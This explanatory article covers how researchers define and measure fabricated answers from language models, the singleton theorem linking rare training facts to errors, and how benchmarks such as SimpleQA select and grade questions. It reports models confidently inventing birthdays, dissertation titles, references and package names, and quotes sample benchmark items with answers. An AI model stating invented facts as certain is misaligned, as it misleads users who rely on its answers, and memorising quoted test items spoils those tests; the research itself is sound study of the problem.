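# Measuring fabrication in language model answers to precise factual and numerical questions

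## What counts as a fabricated answer

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it is given. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and many people use them to look things up. When asked for an exact date, count or name, a model sometimes makes up an answer and states it in the same tone as one it has learned. Researchers usually call a plausible false statement by a model a *hallucination*. To measure the problem, they ask a model short questions with one checkable answer and count how often it is right, is wrong or declines to answer.

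*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-source model at the time. In May 2025, the researchers asked it three times for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in autumn, so all three answers were wrong, but even a reader who didn't know the true date could tell that at least two were false because they differed. Asking the same question repeatedly has since become a method of detecting fabrication. The researchers also asked three models for the title of Kalai's dissertation and got three titles and three years, none of them correct.

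### Fabrication and its near relatives

Fabrication means stating a specific answer as fact without knowledge that supports it, even if the answer is correct. If DeepSeek-V3 had given the correct birthday on a fourth attempt, still without supporting knowledge, that answer would have been a fabrication like the first three.

The definition depends on what a model knows, which is hard to establish. *Inside-Out* (2025), a paper on facts that models hold but do not express, defines a model as knowing the answer to a question if it scores every correct answer above every plausible wrong one, however the question is phrased. By that standard, a single reply is weak evidence of what a model knows, because the procedure that picks the words can produce a wrong answer even when the model gives the right one a higher probability.

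A misremembered fact is one the model has but fails to produce. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, found likely cases among models' false claims about where US senators went to college. The correct college often appeared in a large web corpus that stood in for the models' training text. These cases are likely rather than certain, since a model may not retain a fact that appears in its training text. *Why Does ChatGPT Fall Short in Providing Truthful Answers?* (2023) describes a more direct check. The experimenters first asked for the underlying fact in other words, then repeated the original question in the same conversation. If the model now succeeded, it had the fact and recall had failed. Failed recall explained 6 of 46 errors in an early ChatGPT. The paper attributes the other 40 to facts the model had never memorised, although no tester can try every wording that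 might have brought one out.

An outdated answer does not count as fabricated, because it was true when the training text was written. For example, a model whose training ended before the summer of 2024 would give Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics.

A model can also copy errors from its training text. Ravichander and colleagues mention conspiracy websites that claim Barack Obama was born in Kenya, which a model could repeat faithfully. They measured a less obvious case, in which models writing Python code sometimes import packages that seem invented because they are missing from the public index. Of the 29 such names from Llama-3-70B, 21 appeared in the stand-in corpus. For OLMo, the only model in the comparison with published training data, the figure was 28 of 73. In these cases the model had used a real name outside the context where it made sense, such as the name of a private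 module in someone's project or a package since withdrawn.

An arithmetic slip has little to do with memory. Kalai and colleagues asked models how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, a question that contains everything needed to answer it. The correct answer is 1, but DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and other models gave answers as high as 7. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and answered correctly.

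The last case is an openly labelled guess, such as "I don't know, but I would guess early July." The date may well be wrong, but the model does not present it as fact. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, ask graders to treat "X is true" and "X is likely true" as different claims, and to penalize a model for the second only if it includes something testable, such as a 70% probability.

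An answer can be partly fabricated. If a model has retained only the season of someone's birthday and answers "30 September", the retained information supports the season but not the day, so only the day is fabricated.

### What a wrong answer leaves open

*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a method for training models to be more truthful, sorts answers by whether the model knows the fact and whether it answers correctly, answers incorrectly or refuses. Excluding refusals leaves four cases.

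| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The model knows the fact** | Remembered answer | Misremembered fact, or a slip in working it out |
| **The model does not know the fact** | Lucky invention | Invention that misses; also a copied error or an outdated fact |

A tester who compares answers with the truth sees only the columns. Fabrication belongs to the bottom row, and fills only part of it.

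*Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) used an artificial task to identify unsupported answers that are correct by luck. Qwen3-32B received small tables with one decisive entry marked as not supplied, a tool that would have fetched it, and instructions not to presume anything. In 64 such cases, the model committed to an answer without looking up the entry 21 times. Ten of those answers were wrong and eleven were right by accident. The near-even split reflects the task's design, because Bronder had completed each table in two ways, one of which made the unsupported answer correct. The result shows that lucky answers occur, but not how common they are elsewhere.

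How often a fabricated answer is correct by chance depends on the question. A random guess is right about once in 365 tries for a birthday and half the time for a yes-or-no question, so far fewer fabrications are marked correct on a test of exact dates than on a test of yes-or-no questions. Few guesses are completely random, though. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) notes that models can complete a fact correctly from shallow cues such as a person's name. A model that places everyone with an Italian-sounding surname in Rome will sometimes be right, and a grader will give those answers full credit.

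A grader can also mark an answer wrong when the model did not fabricate it. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a widely used set of 4,326 short questions, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. While checking the set, they found that history.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. If a model learned one of these dates and reproduces it exactly, but the test's official answer is the other, the grader marks the model wrong even though its answer has a source.

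So the number of wrong answers relates to the number of fabrications like this:

wrong answers = fabrications − lucky fabrications + wrong answers with something behind them

If a model fabricates 30 answers in 100, gets 3 of those right by luck, and gives 8 other wrong answers that it misremembered or copied, a tester who counts wrong answers will find 35. Lucky guesses lower the count and the other errors raise it, but these effects won't necessarily cancel. The wrong-answer rate therefore only approximates the fabrication rate. The approximation is probably decent for questions that ask for obscure exact details and poor for questions that invite popular misconceptions.

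It is hard to test directly whether a model knows a fact. Dong and colleagues ask each question six times and treat the fact as known if any of the six answers is right. This is fairly safe for a birthday, but if a question has only two possible answers, six independent random guesses would include at least one right answer about 98% of the time, and fabrications that happened to be right would be counted as knowledge.

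### One question from wording to grade

These difficulties would be worse with essays. A long reply contains dozens of claims, and a grader has to separate them, decide which can be checked and find evidence for each. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) name replies with several vague claims as an obstacle to defining and measuring hallucination. In one of their examples, ChatGPT was asked what PGGB stands for. It replied that the term could mean different things depending on context, which is hard to fault, but then wrongly offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings.

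Short answers can be graded more reliably than long ones. In *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from researchers at Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, the automatic judge of short answers was accurate about 96% of the time. The procedure for long answers agreed with human annotators on 76.8% of claims, and for 15.4% of claims it failed to retrieve evidence that the annotators could find in Wikipedia. However, OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) notes that nobody has established whether a model that does well on short questions also writes long, fact-filled replies accurately.

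The basic test uses *closed-book* questions, which the model must answer from its training alone, without search, tools or supplied documents. The tester holds an *answer key*, the list of answers that the test treats as true. The model may *abstain*, for example by saying "I don't know". A *grader*, either a person or another model, compares each reply with the key and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

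One SimpleQA question that illustrates these parts asks for the day, month and year on which the Recording Industry Association of America certified Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* Gold. Wei and colleagues did not let their question writers ask "when", because "2018", "that autumn" and "a month after release" could all be fair replies. The answer also had to stay the same over time and be possible to find by the end of 2023. The writer then supplied a link to a supporting page and looked at four replies from OpenAI's models. If none was wrong, the writer had to start over with another question.

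Next, a second person answered the question without seeing the first answer. The question was kept only if the two answers matched and their sources came from at least two different websites. This question met both conditions, and its answer in the key is October 23, 2018.

One model answers the question, and a second model grades the reply. A reply is correct if it contains the full date and nothing that contradicts it. A reply of "24 October 2018" is incorrect. "Perhaps 24 October, but I am not sure" is also incorrect, because the rules count a contradiction of the answer key as incorrect even when it is hedged, so a labelled guess gets the same grade as a confident invention. "I don't know" is graded as not attempted.

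An incomplete answer such as "October 2018" is hard to classify. By the written definition, it should count as not attempted, because it leaves out part of the answer but contradicts none of it. However, in a quality check with a third group of human answers, seven that were only incomplete were counted as incorrect, such as a year given without the month that the question also required.

Dates make up about a third of SimpleQA's answers and other numbers another 15%, so cases like this are common. The grade omits information relevant to fabrication. A model that answers 24 October 2018 and one that answers 3 May 2011 both get "incorrect", although the first has very probably retained something about the event and the second has probably made the date up.

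### False to the world, or false to the training data

Researchers also disagree about what the word "hallucination" should cover. Liu and colleagues trace it to work on machine translation around 2019, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then adopted it for any statement that the source document does not support, even a true one. Both uses depend on a source text, so when people began to ask models questions without one, it was no longer clear what an answer had to be faithful to.

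One option is to count an answer as fabricated if it does not match the facts. Ravichander and colleagues count a statement as a hallucination if it departs from established knowledge, or from a document when the user has supplied one. SimpleQA takes the same approach, using its answer key as the record of the facts.

Bang and colleagues argue for the other choice. They define a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text the user gave it. They call falsehood about the world a problem of *factuality* and want separate tests for it. Under this definition, an answer that names an outdated Olympic host is a factual error but not a hallucination, and so is any misconception that the training text supports. Their first main reason is that a model's training data are fixed, whereas the truth about the world changes and people dispute it. The second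 is that the two problems have different remedies. A model that declines to answer when unsure will invent less without learning anything, while a model with access to fresh documents can correct stale facts.

The second reason is a good one, because developers need to know which fault they are repairing. But the definition excuses an answer if any part of the training data supports it, and in a corpus the size of the web some page supports almost anything. A user who is given a false birthplace for a president is misled even if the error came from a website. The definition is also hard to apply, because most developers do not disclose their training data and outsiders cannot check whether it supports an answer.

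For some purposes, the choice of definition makes no difference. Kalai and colleagues use "plausible falsehood", but point out that their mathematical result about rare facts also holds under the other definition, because they assume error-free training data, which cannot support a false statement. The two definitions classify answers differently only when the training data contain errors or have gone out of date, as real training data do.

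The definition determines what a tester can measure. Judging answers against facts about the world requires only an answer key and works for any model, including one whose developer reveals nothing. However, the resulting error rate combines inventions with copied errors and outdated facts. A tester who judges answers against the training data can in principle separate these, and can also measure how often a model declines a question that its training had equipped it to answer, which the answer key alone does not show.

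Bang and colleagues assume that every major model has trained on Wikipedia, so they count a refusal to answer a question drawn from it as a failure. For each run of their short-answer test, a program writes 5,000 new questions from Wikipedia pages, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. Among the models of 2024, GPT-4o refused 4% of the questions and got 45% of the rest wrong, while Llama-3.1-405B refused 57% and got 27% of the rest wrong. On this assumption, Llama appears to have refused many questions whose answers it had the chance to learn, whereas a test that only compared answers with facts about the world would make it look cautious.

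The phrase "had the chance" is the weak point, because a model doesn't necessarily learn what a page in its training data says. Some of those refusals surely came from models that didn't know the answer, and the wrong answers still mix inventions with misremembered facts. The grading is also much the same as SimpleQA's, which compares a short reply with a key. About 80% of SimpleQA's questions draw on Wikipedia anyway, and Bang and colleagues report that the two tests rank models similarly. In practice, the dispute affects how to interpret a wrong answer more than it affects which models are marked wrong.

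Another of their tests avoids the problem by asking about things that do not exist, such as an animal called *Penapis lusitanica*. No model can know anything about it, so a model that describes the animal as real is fabricating under either definition. GPT-4o treated such inventions as real 42% of the time, and Llama-3.1-405B did so 7% of the time. The test isolates fabrication better than any question with a true answer can, but a model that is good at recognizing made-up animals may still invent a real person's birthday.

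## Why facts seen once are often invented

During pretraining, the first stage of its training, a language model learns to continue text. It also learns spelling, because the same words and rules recur in millions of documents, so it writes "Greetings" and not "Greatings" even in a sentence that never appeared in its training text. Birthdays follow no rule, so the dates for a thousand people don't help a model predict the next person's. If that date didn't appear in its training text, the model can only guess.

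*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves a theorem about arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. The theorem doesn't cover systematic facts, such as 572 < 120523, which a model can work out from rules even if nobody has ever written them down. It shows that the rate at which a pretrained model states false arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of the training data made up of *singletons*, facts that appear there exactly once. In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to models that receive questions and can reply "I don't know".

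Singletons matter because of Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose 20 of 100 birthday notices each concern a person who appears in no other notice. A notice picked at random then has a 20% chance of concerning someone the other 99 never mention, so the next notice to arrive has about a 20% chance of concerning someone new. A model may well memorise all 20 facts that appeared once in its training data. The errors the theorem describes come from facts that never appeared there, and the number of singletons indicates how many of those to expect.

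### From writing an answer to judging one

Kalai and colleagues derive the floor by showing that a model that writes valid answers must also, in effect, be able to recognise them. A question about one person's birthday has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 invalid ones, the wrong dates. They consider a test in which half the items are replies drawn from the same source as the training text, which is assumed to contain no errors, and half are wrong dates picked at random. The task, which the paper calls the is-it-valid problem, is to mark each item valid or invalid.

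Any language model can be used as a classifier for this test, because it gives every reply a probability. The classifier marks a reply valid if its probability is above 1/364 (one divided by the number of possible errors) and invalid otherwise. It can mark an error as valid or a valid reply as invalid, and both mistakes make the model's written answers worse.

Each wrong date makes up 1/364 of the invalid half of the test, so accepting one adds only 1/728 to the classifier's misclassification rate. But the classifier accepts a date only when the model gives it a probability above 1/364, so the model writes that date in more than 1 of every 364 replies on average. Accepted wrong dates therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the misclassification rate.

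If it rejects valid replies, the argument needs calibration. Say that 30% of the valid items fall at or below the threshold, which adds 15% to the misclassification rate. A calibrated model gives the replies in that low region about the same total probability as the source text does, so about 30% of its own replies come from there too. Only two replies are valid, and in that region each has a probability of at most 1/364. Nearly all of the 30% must therefore be wrong dates, which is again twice the misclassification rate. Adding the two cases gives

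error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid replies ÷ possible errors) − δ

where δ is the miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the replies above the threshold and the probability that those same replies have in the source text.

Suppose a birthday is missing from the training text and the model gives each of the 365 dates an equal chance. Since 1/365 is just under the threshold, the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. The formula doubles the classifier's error rate and subtracts 2/364, which gives a minimum error rate of 99.5% for the model. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

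### The singleton bound

No other way of sorting the dates would help with an unseen birthday. A classifier that accepts 10% of the dates has a 10% chance of accepting the right one and accepts about 10% of the wrong ones. It fails on 90% of the valid half and 10% of the invalid half, an average of 50%, and every other acceptance rate gives the same average. Twice 50% is everything. So the floor on errors is about equal to the chance that a new example answers a question that the training data never answered, and the singleton rate estimates that chance. With the corrections written out, the bound in *Nature* is

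error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. Its terms are:

- **Error rate**: how often the model gives a wrong answer, when questions come up as often as they do in the training data.
- **sr**, the singleton rate: the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N. An "I don't know" does not count as an answer.
- **E**: the number of possible wrong answers, taken from the question with the fewest. For birthdays it is 364, and the 2 above it stands for the two valid replies.
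- **N**: the number of training examples. The fraction that contains it allows for an unrepresentative sample.
- **δ**: the miscalibration defined above.

Suppose there are 100 million training facts, a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong dates per person. The correction for possible errors is 2/364, or 0.0055. The natural logarithm of 100 million is 18.42, so the sampling correction is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 0.0146. The floor is therefore 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 18%, minus δ. The same singleton rate gives very different floors for other numbers of training facts.

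| Training examples | Sampling correction | Floor, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | None (the sum is −0.71) |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 19.3% |

With 10,000 facts the bound is negative, so the theorem can't guarantee any errors, though a model trained on so few facts may still make many. The bound becomes positive at about 330,000 examples. In the paper's supplement, Kalai and colleagues give the proof and a slightly sharper sampling correction, 6 ln(3N/γ)/√N, where γ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Setting γ to 1% makes the numerator 34.2 + 6 ln N, and the published version rounds 34.2 up to 35. With 10,000 facts, the sharper correction is still 0.895.

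The theorem also shows that no one could prove a much higher floor on the error rate. The supplement describes a perfectly calibrated procedure that memorises every answer in the training data and picks at random when it has none. In the example with 100 million facts, its error rate is at most 20.1%.

The 20% is an illustration, and it is a share of birthday notices, not of people. Suppose 20 people have one notice each and 10 celebrities have eight each. The singleton rate is 20 out of 100 notices, although two thirds of the people appear only once. The error rate is weighted the same way, since it assumes that users ask about celebrities more often. A test made up mostly of obscure questions can therefore produce a far higher error rate than the bound suggests.

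### Calibration and abstention

Whether the floor matters for a given model depends mostly on δ. In the worked example, a δ of 18 percentage points removes it. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because it penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that comes next. If the replies above the threshold had too little total probability, scaling them all up by the same factor would reduce the penalty, so a model with a large δ has not finished learning. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, because a model that gave every possible text the same probability would also have a δ of zero.

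Training after pretraining can change a model's calibration. Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, where its confidence matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. The change is in the expected direction, though an exam with four options is only a rough guide to calibration on questions about birthdays.

The bound therefore doesn't make fabrication inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system with a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never invents an answer, which the bound allows only because the system is badly calibrated. Adding abstentions to the pretraining text would not have the same effect. A calibrated model would learn to say "I don't know" about as often as the phrase appears in the text, which has little to do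 with whether the model has learned the fact.

Poor calibration doesn't by itself prevent fabrication, though. A model that always gives the same wrong date for an unseen birthday has as large a δ as one that always abstains, and the bound rules out neither. More generally, Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove in Kalai and Vempala's original setting that a model that gives any probability to statements outside its training data will, with high probability, give some of it to falsehoods, whether or not the model is calibrated. To avoid invention, a model therefore has to stop producing new arbitrary facts.

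### Tests on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran experiments in which they controlled how often each training fact appeared. Kalai and colleagues write in *Nature* that these follow-up experiments largely corroborate the relationship between singletons, calibration and errors.

The first experiments used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model was trained on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. It then generated 10,000 new lists, and a list counted as false if it matched no real film fact. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false lists rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This slower rise is compatible with the theorem because miscalibration also rose.

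Miao and Kearns then trained four older language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies with details such as birth date, college and employer. The share of facts that appeared only once ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models with fewer of these facts in their data learned faster and produced fewer false details.

The experimenters also deliberately worsened calibration by repeating some training examples. With the singleton rate fixed at about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements from the smaller T5 by about 40%, while its accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same. Late repetition had the opposite effect on the GPT-2 models, which improved by 8–10% only when the repetition came early. These results loosely fit the bound, since higher miscalibration lowers the minimum error rate but the theorem doesn't guarantee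 that the actual rate will fall.

These results support the direction of the relationship more than its size. Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide and did not check it term by term, because the strength of each effect varied a lot between models. The language models were small and were trained on the biographies in later training, whereas the theorem concerns pretraining. The results are also confounded, because fewer singletons in a sample of fixed size usually means fewer distinct facts to store, which would also help a model with limited memory. The review was not fully independent of the theory either. The paper lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of the Georgia Institute of Technology, which match the initials and employers of Kalai and Vempala.

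### Facts that are only partly arbitrary

Kalai and Vempala assume that, after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object that this leaves a model almost no chance of discovering anything. In chemistry, for instance, known compounds make some untested formulas much more plausible than others. They instead assume that the training data make some unseen statements plausible without showing whether they are true. If each of these statements has an even chance of being true, a model that proposes them will make, on average, one discovery for every falsehood. In their experiments on materials and DNA sequences, models trained on more singletons made more correct predictions about results published after their training.

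The objection matters little for birthdays, because the assumption is close to true for them. It matters more for a birthplace or an employer, which a model can partly infer from a name or a profession. Unsupported answers about these facts will be right more often than the theorem allows, so its lower bound on errors may be too high even if the model fabricates just as much.

Das and Srivastava found a different weakness. One version of Kalai and Vempala's theorem has a correction that grows with the amount of training text, so the bound becomes useless when there is enough text. Kalai and Vempala avoided this by also assuming that all unseen facts have the same expected frequency. Das and Srivastava don't need that assumption because they start from the share of a model's output that lies outside its training data. As long as that share stays above zero, more text alone does not eliminate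 the falsehoods.

### Invented references

The singleton bound does not explain why models often invent references to books and articles. Kalai and Vempala point out that authors want people to find their work, so even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on a CV, an institutional page and several indexes. Few references should therefore be singletons. Kalai and colleagues attribute the invented references to poor representation, meaning that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text would.

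Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, gives some evidence that models invent details more often when a fact is rare in the training text. GPT-4.1 recommended five papers on each of twenty computer science topics, and Niimi looked up all 100 in Google Scholar. Nineteen did not exist. Among the other 81, the more citations a paper had, the more closely the model's reference matched the real one (a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count). References became almost word-perfect at about 1,000 citations. The model often got details wrong for papers with a hundred citations, even though such papers are mentioned more than once. Citation counts are only a stand-in for mentions in the training text, and the study covers one model in one field.

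Limited memory would explain the pattern. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, consider a model that has seen every true fact and only has to tell true facts from false ones, but has too little memory to store them exactly. They prove that, under the usual training penalty and when true facts are rare among plausible claims, the best use of that memory is to be confident about every true fact and equally confident about some false ones. They found the same tendency in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones trained on real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books.

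This makes abstention harder than the example of the database and calculator suggests, because a model has to recognise which facts it holds. In Guo and Li's analysis, a memory that recognises every true fact and wrongly accepts one false claim in 1,000 needs about 10 bits per fact. Lowering that rate to one in a million takes about 20. Even one in 1,000 is high for birthdays, because each person has 364 wrong dates. If the errors are independent, the memory would accept at least one wrong date for about 30% of people. Looking facts up avoids this limit, and Kalai and Vempala note that it could work even with a database built only from the model's own training text.

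## Choosing the questions

The singleton theorem applies to questions asked as often as they come up in the training data. Test designers choose their own questions, and how they choose them strongly affects the error rate. The same model would fabricate hardly any answers about capital cities but would almost always invent an answer or abstain when asked for strangers' birthdays.

### Questions written by people

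OpenAI hired people to browse the web and write SimpleQA's questions. The writers had to word each question so that its answer would not change over time. The answer to "Who is Meredith's partner in Grey's Anatomy" depends on when someone asks, so a writer had to name a season. Wei and colleagues did not allow the easier fix of adding "as of 2023" because they considered it contrived. They also used ChatGPT to check the drafts for faults, such as a missing unit of measurement, and returned the faulty ones to their writers.

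Wei and colleagues sorted the questions by topic only afterwards. Science and technology had the most questions, with 858, followed by politics with 709 and art with 550. The most common source after Wikipedia was Fandom, which hosts encyclopaedias written by fans and was used for 410 questions.

Every SimpleQA question needed sources from two different websites, so its answer should appear at least twice on the web. Most of the facts are obscure, but few can be singletons in the strict sense unless a model's training text included only one of the pages.

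### Questions written by a model

Writing and replacing questions by hand is slow. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, automated the work with an agent, a program built on OpenAI's GPT-5. It took facts from authoritative documents, wrote questions about them, and then filtered and revised the drafts. People only reviewed and validated the output. The first version, from November 2025, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose these fields for their economic importance, to avoid trivia. One question is how many arteries cross the pelvic brim to enter the lesser pelvis in adult males.

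Some of the agent's revisions show what it treated as a fault.

| Fault | Draft question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law | Now specifies a Privy Council case from 2020 |
| Relies on the source text | What error appears in "the example of super.prop" | Now asks which JavaScript error results from using the delete operator on super.prop |
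| Ambiguous | How many kilotons a year the Bingham Canyon mine would produce at full capacity, with copper at 70 cents a pound | Removed |
| Relies on the source text | On what exact date someone last modified the Python 3.13 documentation | Removed |

Many court cases address remoteness of damage, which concerns whether a loss was too unlikely to compensate. The first draft of the question therefore had many correct answers, and naming a court and a year was meant to narrow these to one.

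The question about Bingham Canyon, a copper mine in Utah, is harder to fix. It gives a price but no year, and it doesn't specify whether the kilotons are ore or copper. A model could give a real production figure for the mine that differs from the one in the agent's document, and the grader would mark the answer wrong even though the model hadn't fabricated anything.

GPT-5 wrote, filtered and revised every question, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may favour models from the same family. They suggest using several models in future. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries.

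### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

Human question writers repeat themselves. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut OpenAI's question set to less than a quarter of its size, and most of the questions it removed had nothing wrong with their answers. The Google researchers tracked how each filtering step changed the score of their company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The score combines two kinds of accuracy, but because the model attempted nearly every question, its score is close to the percentage it answered correctly.

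| Step | Removed | Left | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | – | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Questions that share a source page | 1,231 | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Questions with similar meaning | 224 | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Questions with similar wording | 207 | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Questions from restricted publishers | 809 | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Rebalancing of answer types and topics | 637 | 1,218 | 54.0 |
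| Conflicting sources, other than for numbers | 101 | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Conflicting sources for numbers | 44 | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Acceptable ranges added to numerical answers | 0 | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Easiest remaining questions | 73 | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The first three cuts removed redundant questions. Haas and colleagues first allowed only one question per source page. They then used a program that turns each question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists. Finally, they compared the exact words and reviewed the closest matches by hand. SimpleQA had eight near-identical questions about Indian vehicle registration offices, seven about episodes of *South Park*, and 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They kept one that asked for the day, month and year of Tipacoque's creation, and dropped others about Motavita and Turbo. They suspect that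 the writers' incentives encouraged this repetition.

Those 119 questions make up 2.75% of SimpleQA. A model that has memorized a list of Colombian founding dates could score up to 2.75 percentage points higher than an otherwise identical model without being more reliable on any other subject.

Redundancy also makes a score less precise than the number of questions suggests. Suppose a model gets 40% of questions right. If all 4,326 questions are unrelated, the typical sampling error is √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 4,326), or about 0.75 percentage points. Now suppose that the model gets the 119 Colombian questions either all right or all wrong. The typical error becomes

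√(0.4 × 0.6 × (4,207 + 119²)) ÷ 4,326 ≈ 1.5 percentage points

which is what about 1,020 unrelated questions would give. This is the extreme case, because a real model will know the dates of some towns and not of others. Still, a single cluster can cancel much of the benefit of a large test.

Gemini's score barely moved during these cuts, but that doesn't show that redundancy was harmless. When several questions shared a page, Haas and colleagues picked one that three other models had all answered wrongly, if there was one. This made the set harder while removing duplicates, and the two effects could have offset each other. The duplicates may also have affected other models' scores more than Gemini's.

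Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask AI companies not to train on their pages. Haas and colleagues also removed questions whose reference pages belonged to publishers with such restrictions for Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, because facts this obscure may appear on very few other sites. If a company honours the request, its model may never have seen the answer, and the question would then measure the company's access to data as much as the model's memory. However, a model with nothing to recall ought to decline, so some of the 809 discarded questions were probably good tests of fabrication.

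Only 145 questions went because their sources conflicted. Those cuts belong to the work of checking the answer key.

### The mix of dates, numbers and names

In SimpleQA, 32.8% of answers are dates and 15.3% are other numbers. In the reduced set, the shares are 22% and 19%, according to the *SimpleQA Verified* page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many such tests. Jackson and colleagues list dates, names, numbers and locations among the answers in AA-Omniscience but don't publish the share of each.

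The mix of questions matters partly because models have different strengths. Suppose model A answers 30% of date questions and 50% of all others correctly, while model B answers 45% of date questions and 44% of all others correctly. With SimpleQA's share of date questions, B leads by 44.3% to 43.4%. With SimpleQA Verified's share, A leads by 45.6% to 44.2%. Haas and colleagues rebalanced the set partly to avoid penalising models for a specific weakness such as handling dates, but no mix is neutral, and theirs reflects a judgement about what a general test should contain.

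The mix of questions also affects how often a model guesses correctly by luck. Even among questions about founding dates, a year is much easier to guess than an exact day. For numerical questions, much depends on how close an answer has to be to count as correct. When Haas and colleagues added acceptable ranges to the numerical answers, Gemini's score rose by 1.9 points on the same 1,073 questions. That change would have had no effect on a set whose answers were all names.

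### Selecting for difficulty

By 2024, older sets such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions had become too easy for the leading models. When every model gets nearly everything right, a test can't measure differences between models or improvements in them. Wei and colleagues therefore required each question to draw at least one wrong reply from the four OpenAI models. For most of the project, all four were versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, the researchers replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5 to let in slightly easier questions, so that the test would also be useful for smaller models.

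A rule like this changes the measured error rate without changing the model. For example, suppose a writer drafts equal numbers of easy and hard questions for a model that never declines to answer. The model gets 95% of the easy ones right and 20% of the hard ones, so it is wrong on 42.5% of the drafts. The writer then asks it each question four times and keeps the question only if at least one reply is wrong. If the replies are independent, the writer keeps about 19% of the easy questions and nearly all the hard ones. The model is wrong 68% of the time on the kept questions.

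SimpleQA's rule also favored questions that models answer wrongly over questions they decline to answer. An abstention didn't count as a wrong reply, so if all four models had replied "I don't know" to a question, the writer would have had to discard it, however hard it was. In OpenAI's description, most questions had to "induce hallucinations". The set therefore probably produces more wrong answers, relative to abstentions, than equally obscure questions chosen without looking at any model's replies. GPT-4o answered 61% of SimpleQA's questions wrongly, but that figure doesn't measure how likely any given factual answer from the model was to be wrong.

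The models used to select questions may also score lower than equally good rivals. Suppose two models each answer 500 of 1,000 draft questions correctly, including 250 that both get right. If a designer keeps only the 500 questions that the first model got wrong, the first model scores zero and the second scores 50%, although they did equally well on the full draft set. Real filters have a milder effect, but they also put the models used for selection at a disadvantage.

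Wei and colleagues checked for such an effect by testing Anthropic's models, which had not been used to select the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 29% of the questions correctly, compared with 38% for GPT-4o, so the set was clearly hard for other models besides OpenAI's. The comparison can't show how many points the selection took off GPT-4o's score, because that would require testing the model on unfiltered draft questions.

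SimpleQA Verified gives a better indication. Haas and colleagues again selected for difficulty, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as filters. They did this because removing bad questions makes a test easier, and they wanted to leave developers about as much room for improvement as before. In the last step, they removed questions that all three models had answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 58.4 to 55.6, almost exactly the drop expected if a model loses 73 questions it had answered correctly.

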